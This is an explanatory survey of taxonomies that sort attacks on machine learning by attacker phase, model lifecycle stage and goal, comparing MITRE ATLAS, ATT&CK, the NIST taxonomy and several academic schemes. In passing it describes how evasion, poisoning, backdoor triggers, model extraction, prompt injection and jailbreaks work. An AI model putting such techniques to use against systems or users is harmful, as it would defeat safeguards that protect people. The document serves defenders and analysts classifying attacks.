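# Stage-based taxonomies of attacks on machine learning systems and their uses

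## What a stage model of an attack is

A stage model divides an attack on a computer system into steps, or into the goals an attacker pursues. Network defenders have used such models since the early 2010s, and security researchers have since adapted them to machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An attacker on these systems often studies the target, builds something to use against it, uses it, and then looks at the result. Agreed names for these stages help analysts tell whether they are describing the same attack, and help defenders look for points where they could have noticed it.

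### The basic attacks

Most of the terms here follow a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute (NIST, 2025). It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and it is usually close to the original. For example, researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Attacks outside research tend to be cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in order to claim unemployment benefits, using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

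Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model's parameters directly. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output when an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern such as a small square of white pixels.

Other attacks take information out of a model. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to learn its architecture or parameters. The attacker usually gets an approximate copy that performs about as well on the same task, and NIST points out that extraction is often only a step towards another attack. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, which can do harm by itself if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. In attribute inference, the attacker works out a sensitive detail of a record they already partly know.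 Property inference reveals something about the dataset as a whole, such as the fraction of people in it who belong to some demographic group.

Prompt injection exploits the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker can put instructions where only data should be, and the model may follow them. The attacker either types the instructions in or plants them in a web page or document that the model will read later. Planting them is called indirect prompt injection.

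What an attacker can do also depends on access. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters and, in NIST's strict definition, its training data. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

Black-box access is a weaker restriction than it sounds. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker can also get around the restriction by training a substitute model, attacking the substitute with full white-box access, and submitting the result to the real target. Adversarial examples often transfer between models in this way, apparently because models trained for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries.

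### Three meanings of "stage"

"Stage" has three meanings in this literature. An attacker phase is a step in the attacker's work (preparation, execution or evaluation). A lifecycle stage is the point in the target model's life when the attack hits it, most often training or deployment. An intermediate goal is what the attacker wants from a particular move, such as getting access or avoiding detection.

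In an invented example, a bank uses a model to screen payments for fraud. Someone with accounts at the bank sends payments and records which ones the model flags. They train a copy of the model on those results, adjust a fraudulent payment until the copy accepts it, submit that payment to the bank, and check whether it went through.

The table labels each step in all three ways. The goals come from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, which runs federally funded research centres in the United States, calls these goals tactics.

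| Step | Attacker phase | Lifecycle stage of the bank's model | Intermediate goal (ATLAS tactic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the detector | Preparation | Deployment | Gain access to the model (AI Model Access) |
| Train a copy | Preparation | None: the attacker works offline | Tailor the attack (AI Attack Staging) |
| Craft a payment that fools the copy | Preparation | None: the attacker works offline | Tailor the attack (AI Attack Staging) |
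| Submit the payment | Execution | Deployment | Get past the detector (Defense Evasion) or do the damage (Impact) |
| Check the result | Evaluation | Deployment | Confirm that the attack works (AI Attack Staging) |

The bank's model is in deployment throughout the attacker's three phases. The attacker trains a model of their own, but the bank finished training its model long before. These two kinds of training are easy to confuse. HiddenLayer's *The Machine Learning Adversary Lifecycle*, an article by a security company, sets the attacker's lifecycle beside the developers' and lists the training of substitute models under "training-time attacks", next to poisoning. By NIST's definitions, only poisoning belongs there, because only poisoning interferes with the victim's training.

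A single backdoor attack spans two lifecycle stages, because the attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and later present it in an input to the deployed model. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

The goals do not match the phases either. AI Attack Staging covers most of the preparation and then applies again at the end, when the attacker is already evaluating, because the ATLAS entry for Verify Attack describes checking as preparation. An attacker may confirm once that an attack works and then use it against many devices that run the same model. The ATLAS record of a Microsoft exercise follows this order: an in-house team of attackers first tested its adversarial examples on the production system and then replayed them for real. In the bank example, the label fits if the payment was a trial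 for larger ones, but if the thief wanted only that one payment, the check has no obvious tactic.

Submitting the payment is also ambiguous. It seems defensible to class it as Defense Evasion, because the fraud detector it evades is security software, or as Impact, because evading the detector is itself the harm. Neither label covers the thief's ultimate goal, which is money, because a tactic is only the immediate reason for a move.

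### From the kill chain to tactics and techniques

Computer security took the idea of an attack as a chain from the armed forces. US military planners divide the engagement of a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They call this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, used the idea to describe what an intruder does to a defender. All three worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and they had in mind well-funded groups that spend years stealing economic or military secrets. Others had already divided attacks into phases. The security firm Mandiant had proposed an "exploitation life cycle" in 2010, but it covered only what happens after the intruder is in.

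The intrusion kill chain has seven steps:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings.
2. Weaponization: they combine an exploit with a remote-access program in something deliverable, often a PDF or an Office document.
3. Delivery: they get it to the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB drives.
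4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, usually through a software flaw, sometimes because a user fell for a trick.
5. Installation: a remote-access program or backdoor (here in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer) gives the intruder a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: the infected machine connects to a server that the intruder runs, and the intruder can now operate it by hand.
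7. Actions on objectives: only at this point does the intruder do what they came for, typically copying data out.

Because the steps come in a fixed order, an investigator who detects an intruder at installation can assume that the four earlier steps succeeded and look for their traces. The fixed order is also why defenders hope that stopping any one step will stop the attack.

ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruder behaviour, grew out of exercises on a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a shared and fairly detailed vocabulary. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) argue that the kill chain and similar models are useful for understanding an attacker's broad aims but are too coarse to show individual actions, how those actions relate to one another, or which data and defences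 apply to each.

Their solution has two levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is a method of reaching it. If the tactic is Credential Access, one technique is to dump stored passwords from the operating system. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, unlike the stages of the kill chain, the tactics have no order, and a single intrusion need not include all of them, because an intruder's goals change during the operation. MITRE regards the two models as complementary, with ATT&CK being more detailed.

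Tactics work as tags, so one technique can have several. An action's tactic depends on its purpose. Deleting files counts as evading defences if the intruder wants to hide their tracks, but as Impact if they want to hurt the victim, and Strom and colleagues list the two deletions under different techniques. This makes descriptions more accurate, but the analyst has to judge the intruder's motive, and a log of deleted files may not be enough to establish it.

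The list of tactics also depends on the editors' judgement, and it changes. MITRE released ATT&CK in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026) lists 227 techniques under 15 tactics for the part that covers company networks and cloud services. Some of the growth came from splitting categories. Collecting data was part of Exfiltration until the editors decided that gathering information and removing it happen at different times and leave traces in different places. MITRE's *Updates* (April 2026) reports that Defense Evasion was also split, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS still had Defense Evasion as a single tactic in its July 2026 release.

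### Why machine learning needed its own version

According to Hutchins and colleagues, the essence of an intrusion is that the attacker has to build a payload that gets through a boundary, establish a presence inside, and act from there. The thief in the bank example does none of this. They use the payment service as any customer would, and the harm comes from the model's wrong answer to an ordinary query.

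Some of the seven steps still fit loosely. The first payments are reconnaissance, the crafted payment is the weapon, and submitting it is delivery. But there is no malicious code to run, so exploitation can only mean that the model made a mistake. Nothing corresponds to installation or to command and control, so a bank that watches for malware or suspicious outgoing connections will find neither. The final check doesn't fit any step either, because the seven-step version omits "assess", the last step of the military chain.

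The bank can monitor or limit queries, so it has some chance of noticing the first step. It cannot see the attacker train the copy, or the hundreds of failed attempts on it that may come before a payment that works. MITRE notes in ATLAS that some staging techniques are hard to mitigate for this reason. Checking the attack can be nearly as hard to notice, because it takes few queries, or none if the attacker tests only on the copy. Intruders in 2011 also prepared out of sight, building their infected documents on their own machines. With machine learning, though, the target's own answers supply the material for a working imitation of it, on which the attacker can rehearse.

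An attacker who poisons training data may not have to approach the victim. Publishers often distribute large training datasets as lists of web addresses. Someone who buys an expired domain on such a list can change the content at those addresses, and developers who use the dataset will download the altered content themselves.

MITRE (2023) says it created ATLAS because of this widening of the attack surface, and that it modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK to complement it. The fact sheet cites an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of more than $77 million. ATT&CK is still necessary because AI systems run on ordinary computers and are open to ordinary break-ins. NIST leaves those break-ins to the older cybersecurity taxonomies, but ATLAS covers many of them through tactics it shares with ATT&CK, such as Credential Access and Lateral Movement.

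### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Stage models for machine learning describe attacks on AI systems, in which someone makes a model misbehave or gets information out of it. Attackers also use AI as a tool against other targets, which is a separate subject. For example, ATT&CK's October 2026 release added a campaign covering a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the intruders used AI.

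The catalogues do not cleanly separate attacks on AI from attacks that use AI. The same ATT&CK release introduced both "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques, and ATLAS has an entry for services that resell access to commercial AI models. Some customers of these services query a model at large scale to copy it, which is an attack on AI. Others use the model to write malicious commands or phishing messages, and the victim is whoever receives them.

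## Classifying an attack by phase, by model lifecycle and by goal

Researchers have published many taxonomies of attacks on machine learning, which use the same words with different meanings. Readers therefore need to know which taxonomy a label such as "white-box" or "evaluation" comes from for it to be useful. The taxonomies differ mainly because their creators wanted to know different things. One of the earliest doesn't divide attacks into stages.

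### Influence, violation and specificity

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, wrote about classifiers that separate harmful input from harmless input, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. They wanted a complete list of the kinds of attack on such a system, so that its designers could test it against each kind. They place an attack on three axes:

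- Influence: a causative attack changes what the model learns, through control over training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits the finished model.
- Security violation: in an integrity attack, harmful input gets through (a false negative). In an availability attack, the system blocks harmless input (a false positive), so legitimate users lose the service.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them.

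Two options on each of three axes make eight classes, although Barreno and colleagues regard every axis as a spectrum, specificity above all.

Most of the examples come from spam. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer can send harmless emails containing the words of a future spam message, so that the filter learns to accept those words. In a causative availability attack, someone who wants to disrupt a person's email can send them spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter starts to block ordinary mail. Swapping well-known spam words for rarer synonyms is an exploratory integrity attack.

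Exploratory availability attacks were harder to illustrate. In Barreno and colleagues' example, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, and the bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This doesn't involve fooling the filter, and they concede that attacks of this class on the learning component are uncommon. They suggest that if a filter analyses images slowly, an attacker could send it a great many images. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, lists similar attacks as an established type, "resource-latency attacks", which slow a model down.

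The influence axis records whether the attacker controls training data, but the amount also matters. Barreno and colleagues cite a theorem by Kearns and Li for an attacker who can write a fraction β of the training examples at will. This attacker can in general prevent the learner from reaching an error rate of at most ε once β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For a target of 10% error, about 9% of the training data is enough. The theorem covers all four causative classes because the bound doesn't depend on which errors the attacker wants.

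Barreno and colleagues also describe attacks as a game. Each move is the choice of an entire strategy, so the moves don't correspond to attacker phases. For example, if the attacker sends a thousand test messages to learn how a filter behaves, all of them are part of one move. The defender moves first by choosing a learning procedure. In an exploratory attack, the attacker then chooses a procedure for producing the inputs the model will be tested on. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses a procedure for tampering with the training data. The model is then trained and run on the inputs, and each side adds up its losses. The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has, and the other two axes determine which errors lead to large losses.

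One attack in their survey shows how a single category can hide an attack's separate steps. Autograph watched a network for infected machines and wrote rules to block their traffic. To attack it, Chung and Mok first had their machine scan the network so that Autograph would take it for an infected one. The machine then sent packets that resembled legitimate traffic to some service, and Autograph learned to block that service. The scan only served to make Autograph learn from the packets, and a defender who recognised it as a trick could have stopped the attack there. Barreno and colleagues classify both steps together as a single causative availability attack.

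Their scheme also has no category for privacy attacks. Both of its security violations are misclassifications, and membership inference doesn't need any. Later writers have kept the vocabulary and added privacy. *FRAME* makes privacy attacks a third objective and counts membership inference as exploratory. It also puts "causative" and "exploratory" under the heading "attack phase", which is unfortunate because the two words describe whether the attacker interferes with the victim's training, and that is much closer to a lifecycle stage than to a step in the attacker's own work.

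### Preparation, manifestation and two kinds of evaluation

Pitropakis, Panaousis and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Survey of Attacks Against Machine Learning*, did divide attacks into phases. In preparation, attackers identify their resources and gather the intelligence they need for a plan. In manifestation, they launch the attack. A further heading, attack evaluation, covers its impact. The features under each are as follows:

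- Preparation: what the attacker knows, whether the target algorithm does classification, clustering or a hybrid of the two, and whether the attacker uses game theory to anticipate the defender.
- Manifestation: whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate, whether it is poisoning or evasion, and whether several attackers collude.
- Attack evaluation: whether the impact was established analytically, in simulation or by experiment, and whether it consists of false positives, false negatives, both, or less accurate clustering.

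Almost none of these features are actions the attacker takes. The target algorithm, for instance, is a property of the victim. The phases are headings for sorting an attack's properties, which suits Pitropakis and colleagues' aim of classifying papers. They covered only poisoning and evasion, so privacy attacks are missing again.

Collusion is their most distinctive feature. Most of the literature assumes a lone attacker, but several attackers can work together to cover their tracks or be more efficient, which matters for any defence that counts suspicious queries per account.

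They define attacker knowledge by whether the attacker knows the ground truth (K1), which seems to mean correctly labelled data, and the learning algorithm (K2). An attacker who knows neither has black-box access, and one who knows both has white-box access. They define grey-box access as "K1 or K2", which read literally includes white-box attackers too, so they presumably mean exactly one of the two.

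The two facts do not include the parameters of the trained model, so this definition conflicts with the one in the NIST taxonomy, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. If someone has the training data and knows the algorithm but has never seen the parameters, Pitropakis and colleagues would call this white-box access, while the NIST definitions make it grey-box. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) wrongly attributes to the 2019 taxonomy today's usual meaning of white-box, which is complete knowledge of the architecture, weights and gradients.

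*Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacker's work into three phases to find the points at which one attack could help another. In preparation, the attacker collects information about the target (such as examples of its inputs and outputs), chooses or develops an algorithm, and sets up software and computing power. The attacker may also train a shadow model, a stand-in for the target. In execution, the attacker runs the attack against the target and records the target's responses. In evaluation, the attacker measures how well the attack worked, studies the errors it caused, and uses the findings to improve the next attempt.

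The meaning of "evaluation" changed between 2019 and 2025. Pitropakis and colleagues (2019) use it mostly for the work researchers do to show in a paper how much damage a new attack does. Liu and colleagues (2025) use it for an attacker's review of their own results. This review often requires querying the target again, and a defender may be able to see those queries. It also leads back to preparation, so a persistent attacker goes through the three phases many times, whereas evaluation in the 2019 sense happens once, when the researchers write up their results.

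The definitions do not always separate preparation from execution clearly. Liu and colleagues classify making adversarial examples as execution. This works when the attacker makes them by querying the target, changing the input a little each time and keeping the changes that help. But the thief in the bank example ran the same kind of search offline on a copy of the model, which makes more sense to count as preparation. A workable convention is to count anything run against the target to achieve the attack's purpose as execution, and anything run beforehand on the attacker's own machines as preparation.

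Their evaluation phase is also rather broad. Their introduction says it includes "any post-exploitation activities", which would put the thief's use of the stolen money in the same phase as checking that the payment went through. An analyst who codes incidents would do better to separate the two.

### Stages in the life of the model

Lifecycle taxonomies classify attacks by the stage of the victim model's life at which they occur. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) divides the life of an image classifier into five stages and sorts three families of attack among them. In the pre-training stage, the developer collects and prepares data, and an attacker can slip in poisoned samples. In the training stage, an attacker who controls the training process can build in a backdoor directly. In the post-training stage, an attacker with access to the finished model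 can edit its parameters. In the deployment stage, the model is installed on a device, where an attacker can flip individual bits in its memory. In the inference stage, the model answers queries, and an attacker can submit adversarial examples.

Wu and colleagues use the term "weight attacks" for the two kinds of tampering with a finished model. As with backdoors, the attacker makes the change at one stage, and it takes effect at inference, when the model gives a wrong answer. A record of such an attack should therefore include both the stage of injection and the stage of activation, since different people may be responsible for each.

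A taxonomy can include a stage at which no successful attack on a real system is known. Wu and colleagues, for example, knew of no successful weight attack on a system in real use. They think this is because flipping chosen bits takes special equipment or knowledge of computer architecture that most AI researchers lack.

What ties the three families together is a mathematical definition. In slightly simplified notation, let x be an ordinary input with correct label y, and let x′ be the attacker's version of it, for which the attacker wants the label y′. Let f be the clean model and f′ the model after tampering. An attacker who plants a backdoor tries to make this sum as small as possible:

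D(x, x′) + L(f′(x), y) + L(f′(x′), y′)

D measures how different two inputs are, and L is a loss, which is small when the model's answer matches the given label. The first term is small if the altered input looks ordinary. The second is small if the tampered model still gets ordinary inputs right, so nobody becomes suspicious. The third is small if the model gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. For an adversarial example, f replaces f′ throughout, because the attacker changes only the input. For a weight attack, Wu and colleagues add a term that keeps the new parameters close to the old ones and another that requires the original model to be right about ordinary inputs.

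The formula limits the taxonomy to attacks that cause selective errors and otherwise stay hidden. Membership inference produces no wrong answer y′, so it isn't adversarial machine learning by this definition. The second term also excludes crude sabotage. If an attacker poisons a spam filter until it blocks everybody's mail, f′ is wrong about ordinary inputs, and the formula counts the attack as a failure.

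Taxonomies use stage names differently, which can confuse readers who move between them. Wu and colleagues use "pre-training" for what happens before training. People who build large language models use it for the first and largest part of training itself, as does the NIST taxonomy. "Post-training" is ambiguous in the same way. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), it refers to the further training that shapes how a model follows instructions and what it refuses. Wu and colleagues also separate deployment from inference, while Vassilev and colleagues use "deployment" for both, so the same evasion attack occurs "at inference" in the first taxonomy and "at deployment" in the second.

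A lifecycle scheme can also make attacks look more separate than they are. In 2023 Wu and colleagues wrote that their three families of attack are hard to combine into a single attack because they occur at different stages. But they also reported that attackers had used adversarial perturbations as backdoor triggers, so techniques from at least one family were already being used in another. In the abstract of the journal version, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that isolated defences are not enough against coordinated attacks across several stages, which seems to me a better reading of their evidence.

 

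Liu and colleagues instead considered a single lifecycle stage, inference, and found combinations of attacks by dividing up the attacker's work.

### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other media. They then classify attacks on each by learning stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

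| Axis | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning stage | Training; deployment | Training (pre-training and fine-tuning); deployment |
| Goal | Availability; integrity; privacy | Availability; integrity; privacy; misuse |
| Capability | Control of training data, of the model, of test data or of source code; query access; label limit | Control of training data, of the model or of resources; query access |
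| Knowledge | White-box, grey-box or black-box | White-box, grey-box or black-box |

Integrity is broader here than in 2010, when it was defined by false negatives. It covers any attack that makes a system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it was designed to produce. Privacy covers secrets about the model as well as about the people in its training data.

Generative AI is treated separately partly because different companies may train a large model, adapt it and build it into a product, which gives an attacker more organisations to target. The extra goal, misuse, covers attackers who want only to get round the restrictions developers place on harmful output. The extra capability, resource control, is the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read while it works, which indirect prompt injection requires.

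Unlike the other items on the list, "label limit" is a restriction. The attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. This matters in malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared service but antivirus software labels them as malicious or benign.

Attackers can use the same technique for different goals. In the index for generative AI, prompt injection appears under all four goals, so readers of an incident report that mentions only "prompt injection" can't tell whether the attacker stole data, disrupted a service or did something else. The index also lists supply chain attacks alongside the goals, although a supply chain is a route into a system rather than a goal.

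The capability categories don't show how the attacker gained each capability. Someone who bought an expired domain and someone who stole an employee's password may both gain control of training data, and they get the same label even though they pose very different problems for a defender.

### Two attacks in five schemes

A poisoning attack and a membership inference attack show how much the schemes differ. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated the poisoning attack in 2008, using spam padded with ordinary words against SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the mail it receives. Vassilev and colleagues describe the attacker as knowing the algorithm, the training data and the model.

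The membership inference attack is the shadow-model version that Liu and colleagues describe. The attacker has data that resembles the target's training data and trains a shadow model on part of it. Since the attacker knows which records they used, they can train a second classifier to distinguish the shadow model's outputs on those records from its outputs on the rest. They then query the target with a record and use the classifier to infer from the output whether that record was in the target's training data.

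| Scheme | Poisoning the spam filter | Membership inference with a shadow model |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Exploratory; no security violation fits |
| Pitropakis and colleagues | Preparation: white-box, against a classifier. Manifestation: poisoning, indiscriminate, no collusion. Evaluation: more false positives, shown by experiment | Preparation: probably grey-box, against a classifier. Manifestation: no attack type fits. Evaluation: no loss of accuracy to measure |
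| Liu and colleagues | Preparation: collect words and write the messages. Execution: send them. Evaluation: check whether legitimate mail disappears | Preparation: train the shadow model and the classifier. Execution: query the target and judge its answer. Evaluation: estimate the error rate and adjust |
| Wu and colleagues | Outside the definition, because the filter fails on ordinary mail. The tampering would fall in the pre-training stage | Outside the definition, because the model makes no error. The query would fall in the inference stage |
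| Vassilev and colleagues | Training stage, availability, control of training data, white-box | Deployment stage, privacy, query access, black-box |

Liu and colleagues left training-time attacks out of their study, so the poisoning entry in their row extends their definitions to a case they did not consider. The definitions only partly fit poisoning. Between execution and evaluation, the attacker has to wait for the victim to retrain the filter. The attack fails without this retraining, but no phase covers it because the phases include only the attacker's actions.

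The lifecycle stage of the poisoning is debatable too. The messages arrive while the filter is in daily use, so it is in deployment and in training at once. This overlap is common in practice. Vassilev and colleagues list several real poisoning incidents, among them Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted less than a day. In each case the attackers acted after release and relied on the system to keep learning. For such systems, "training stage" can only mean that the attack works through what the model learns, not that it happens before release.

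Membership inference is hard to classify by the attacker's access. Liu and colleagues call the shadow-model attack black-box, as do Vassilev and colleagues. But the attacker needs data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and Liu and colleagues note that much of the black-box literature also allows the attacker to know the model's architecture. Vassilev and colleagues list both as typical grey-box assumptions. It is safer to record what data and knowledge the attacker had than to rely on the black-box or grey-box label.

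### Choosing a scheme

The right scheme depends on the decision it has to support. A designer deciding what to test a filter or detector against can start from the eight classes of Barreno and colleagues, which are quick to apply and make it obvious when a class is untested. The classes don't cover privacy, which the designer will have to add, or the order in which an attack unfolds. The features that Pitropakis and colleagues list are still convenient for comparing research papers on poisoning and evasion, provided the reviewer states which definition of white-box applies.

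Attacker phases help people reconstruct what an attacker did or work out where one attack could feed into another, but they do not identify which part of the victim's system was exposed. An organisation that has to decide which team guards what needs lifecycle stages. These leave out whatever the attacker does on their own machines, which was most of the attacker's work in the bank example.

Broad stages may also be too coarse for products built on language models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* treats the stages as security boundaries. It objects to "poisoning" as a single category because an attacker might poison the pre-training data, the documents the model searches, its stored memory or the logs that defenders use for monitoring. The repairs also differ, since removing a bad document takes much less work than retraining a model.

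The NIST terms are the sensible default for documents that others will have to read, such as standards or contracts, because they have the broadest coverage and each axis has a written definition. They don't describe the order of steps in an attack, so two attacks with the same stage, goal, capability and knowledge may have unfolded quite differently.

Under any scheme, it is usually better to classify each step of an attack than the attack as a whole. The 2026 survey describes a realistic attacker who starts as an ordinary user with black-box access, poisons a public web page, waits for an AI system to retrieve it, and uses the system's resulting behaviour to gain further access. No single entry for access or capability would fit every step. A step-by-step record could describe each one correctly and include the attacker's immediate goal, which ATLAS supplies.

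## How MITRE ATLAS is organised

ATLAS provides the fixed lists of goals (tactics) and methods (techniques) that an analyst needs to code an attack step by step. MITRE publishes the catalogue as one structured text file that people can read and programs can process. The July 2026 release (2026.07) contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of a technique. It also contains case studies, as well as mitigations against particular techniques. A further list connects these entries: a technique "achieves" a tactic, a sub-technique "specializes" a technique, and a mitigation "mitigates" a technique.

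### The 16 tactics

The table lists the tactics in MITRE's order, with the number of techniques under each. The numbers add up to 111, more than the total number of techniques, because eight techniques belong to more than one tactic.

| | Tactic | What the attacker wants | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Information about the AI system, for planning | 8 |
| 2 | Resource Development | Accounts, servers, datasets and tools for the attack | 10 |
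| 3 | Initial Access | A way into the AI system | 7 |
| 4 | AI Model Access | Some level of access to a model | 4 |
| 5 | Execution | To run malicious code through AI files or software | 6 |
| 6 | Persistence | A foothold that survives restarts and password changes | 9 |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Higher-level permissions | 4 |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | To escape detection by AI-enabled security software | 15 |
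| 9 | Credential Access | Account names and passwords | 7 |
| 10 | Discovery | Knowledge of the victim's AI environment | 9 |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Control of further systems in that environment | 3 |
| 12 | Collection | Models, data and other material worth taking | 4 |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging | An attack tailored to the target | 6 |
| 14 | Command and Control | A channel for controlling compromised AI systems | 4 |
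| 15 | Exfiltration | To get stolen models or information out | 6 |
| 16 | Impact | To manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or erode confidence in them | 9 |

MITRE links 14 of these tactics to counterparts in ATT&CK, but it rewrote the definitions to mention AI, and some definitions no longer fit the techniques listed under them. The definition of Defense Evasion is about AI-enabled security software such as malware detectors, but its techniques include LLM Jailbreak, in which the attacker gets a language model to drop its own restrictions. Execution is defined as running malicious code, yet it is the only tactic assigned to prompt injection, where the attacker may write only ordinary sentences. The entry for prompt injection also describes it as a possible route to initial access. When classifying an attack, it is safer to look up the technique and see which tactics MITRE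 assigns to it than to start from the tactic definitions.

The links to ATT&CK have also become less exact since it split its own Defense Evasion in two.

### The two tactics that exist only in ATLAS

AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no ATT&CK counterpart. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, and MITRE lists four:

- AI Model Inference API Access: the attacker sends queries through the interface that the provider offers its customers, and reads the answers.
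- AI-Enabled Product or Service: the attacker uses a product that has a model inside it, as the thief used the bank's payment service.
- Physical Environment Access: the attacker changes what the model's sensors pick up, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign.
- Full AI Model Access: the attacker has white-box access, which MITRE defines as complete knowledge of the architecture, the parameters and the categories the model can output.

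This definition of white-box access leaves out the training data, which NIST's strict definition includes.

Unlike an intruder in an ordinary break-in, someone attacking a model can often buy access from the victim. MITRE describes this access as legitimate in its entry for the first technique under AI Model Access. A log entry that matches AI Model Access is therefore not a sign of an attack, since every paying customer produces one.

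Initial Access means a foothold in a network or on a device, which is different from access to the model. An attacker can have either without the other. Someone with a stolen password may get into a company's network and never find the model, while a customer can query the model without entering the network.

In the AI Attack Staging tactic, the attacker uses knowledge of the target to tailor the attack. Its six techniques are Create Proxy AI Model (a stand-in for the target), Craft Adversarial Data, Manipulate AI Model, Verify Attack, Generate Deepfakes and Generate Malicious Commands. The last two use AI as the attacker's tool, so the tactic includes both attacks on AI and attacks that use it.

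AI Attack Staging is hard to distinguish from Resource Development. MITRE classifies writing custom attack software for one victim's model as Resource Development, but running that software to produce an adversarial image as AI Attack Staging. Retrieval Content Crafting, in which the attacker writes text that a language-model system is likely to look up, falls under Resource Development, although such text can be tailored to its target as closely as an adversarial image can.

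### Tactics are goals, not periods of time

MITRE numbers the ATLAS tactics from 1 to 16, but attacks don't always follow that order. The numbering makes ATLAS look like a timeline, as do the definitions that refer to "other phases of the adversary lifecycle". The order roughly fits an intruder who breaks into a network, finds a model, collects a copy and prepares an attack on it, which may be why AI Attack Staging comes thirteenth, right after Collection. In the bank example, however, the thief did most of the staging before submitting anything fraudulent.

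Model access best shows why ATLAS tactics are hard to read as successive stages. According to MITRE, an attacker can use the same query interface to find out which categories a model recognises (Discovery), test an adversarial example (AI Attack Staging) and submit that example to cause harm (Impact). The attacker has model access throughout, so it makes little sense to treat it as a stage that ends before the next begins.

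A technique can also serve several goals and so fall under several tactics. Evade AI Model falls under Initial Access when an attacker fools a face-recognition login, Defense Evasion when an attacker gets malware past a detector, and Impact when the model's mistake is itself the harm. AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which the attacker makes an AI agent use the tools connected to it, falls under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement.

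MITRE lists each of the other 93 techniques under only one tactic, sometimes an odd one. Training Data Poisoning, for example, comes only under Persistence. That suits an intruder who wants to leave something behind in a training pipeline, but not a spammer who poisons a filter by sending it email, since the spammer never had a foothold to keep. To record the damage, the analyst has to add a second technique, such as Erode AI Model Integrity, which comes under Impact.

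When an action can serve two purposes, MITRE sometimes creates two techniques for it. Train Proxy via Replication and Extract AI Model both mean copying a private model through its answers to queries, and the two entries share much of their wording. MITRE puts the first under AI Attack Staging, because the copy is used to prepare another attack, and the second under Exfiltration, because the copy itself is the attacker's goal. An analyst who sees only the queries can't tell which technique applies.

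### What happened to evaluation

ATLAS has no tactic for evaluation, which Liu and colleagues treat as the last phase of an attack. It covers the attacker's testing with a single technique, Verify Attack, which belongs to the AI Attack Staging tactic and so counts as preparation.

The entry describes an attacker who tests the attack through the query interface or on an offline copy of the model, gains confidence that it works, and then carries it out when they choose. The attacker may digitally test an attack they will later carry out physically, such as wearing a printed pattern in front of a camera. The entry for Black-Box Transfer, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on proxy models and uses them against the target, adds a feedback loop in which the attacker can check an example against the target and use the result to train the proxies further. Liu and colleagues describe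 much the same loop, but ATLAS treats it as part of the preparation.

MITRE's choice has some merit, because defenders gain more from noticing a test before the attack than from knowing how the attacker reviewed it afterwards, and much of that review leaves no trace. But Verify Attack doesn't cover an attacker who learns what worked and what failed only after the real attempt. When an attack takes several rounds, a record in ATLAS terms will include each attempt but may omit what the attacker learned from the one before.

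ATLAS has no evaluation phase for attackers, but it uses "evaluation" and similar words for defenders' work. One of the lifecycle phases that MITRE attaches to mitigations is AI Model Evaluation, when developers test their own model. In July 2026 MITRE also added a mitigation called AI Red Team, advising organisations to have their own team imitate attackers. MITRE divides such an exercise into planning and scoping, executing, and assessing, which resemble preparation, execution and evaluation.

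### Platforms

Each technique also carries one or more platform labels, which record the kind of system it concerns:

- Predictive AI: Discover AI Model Ontology, for example, means finding out which categories a model can output, so it has only this label.
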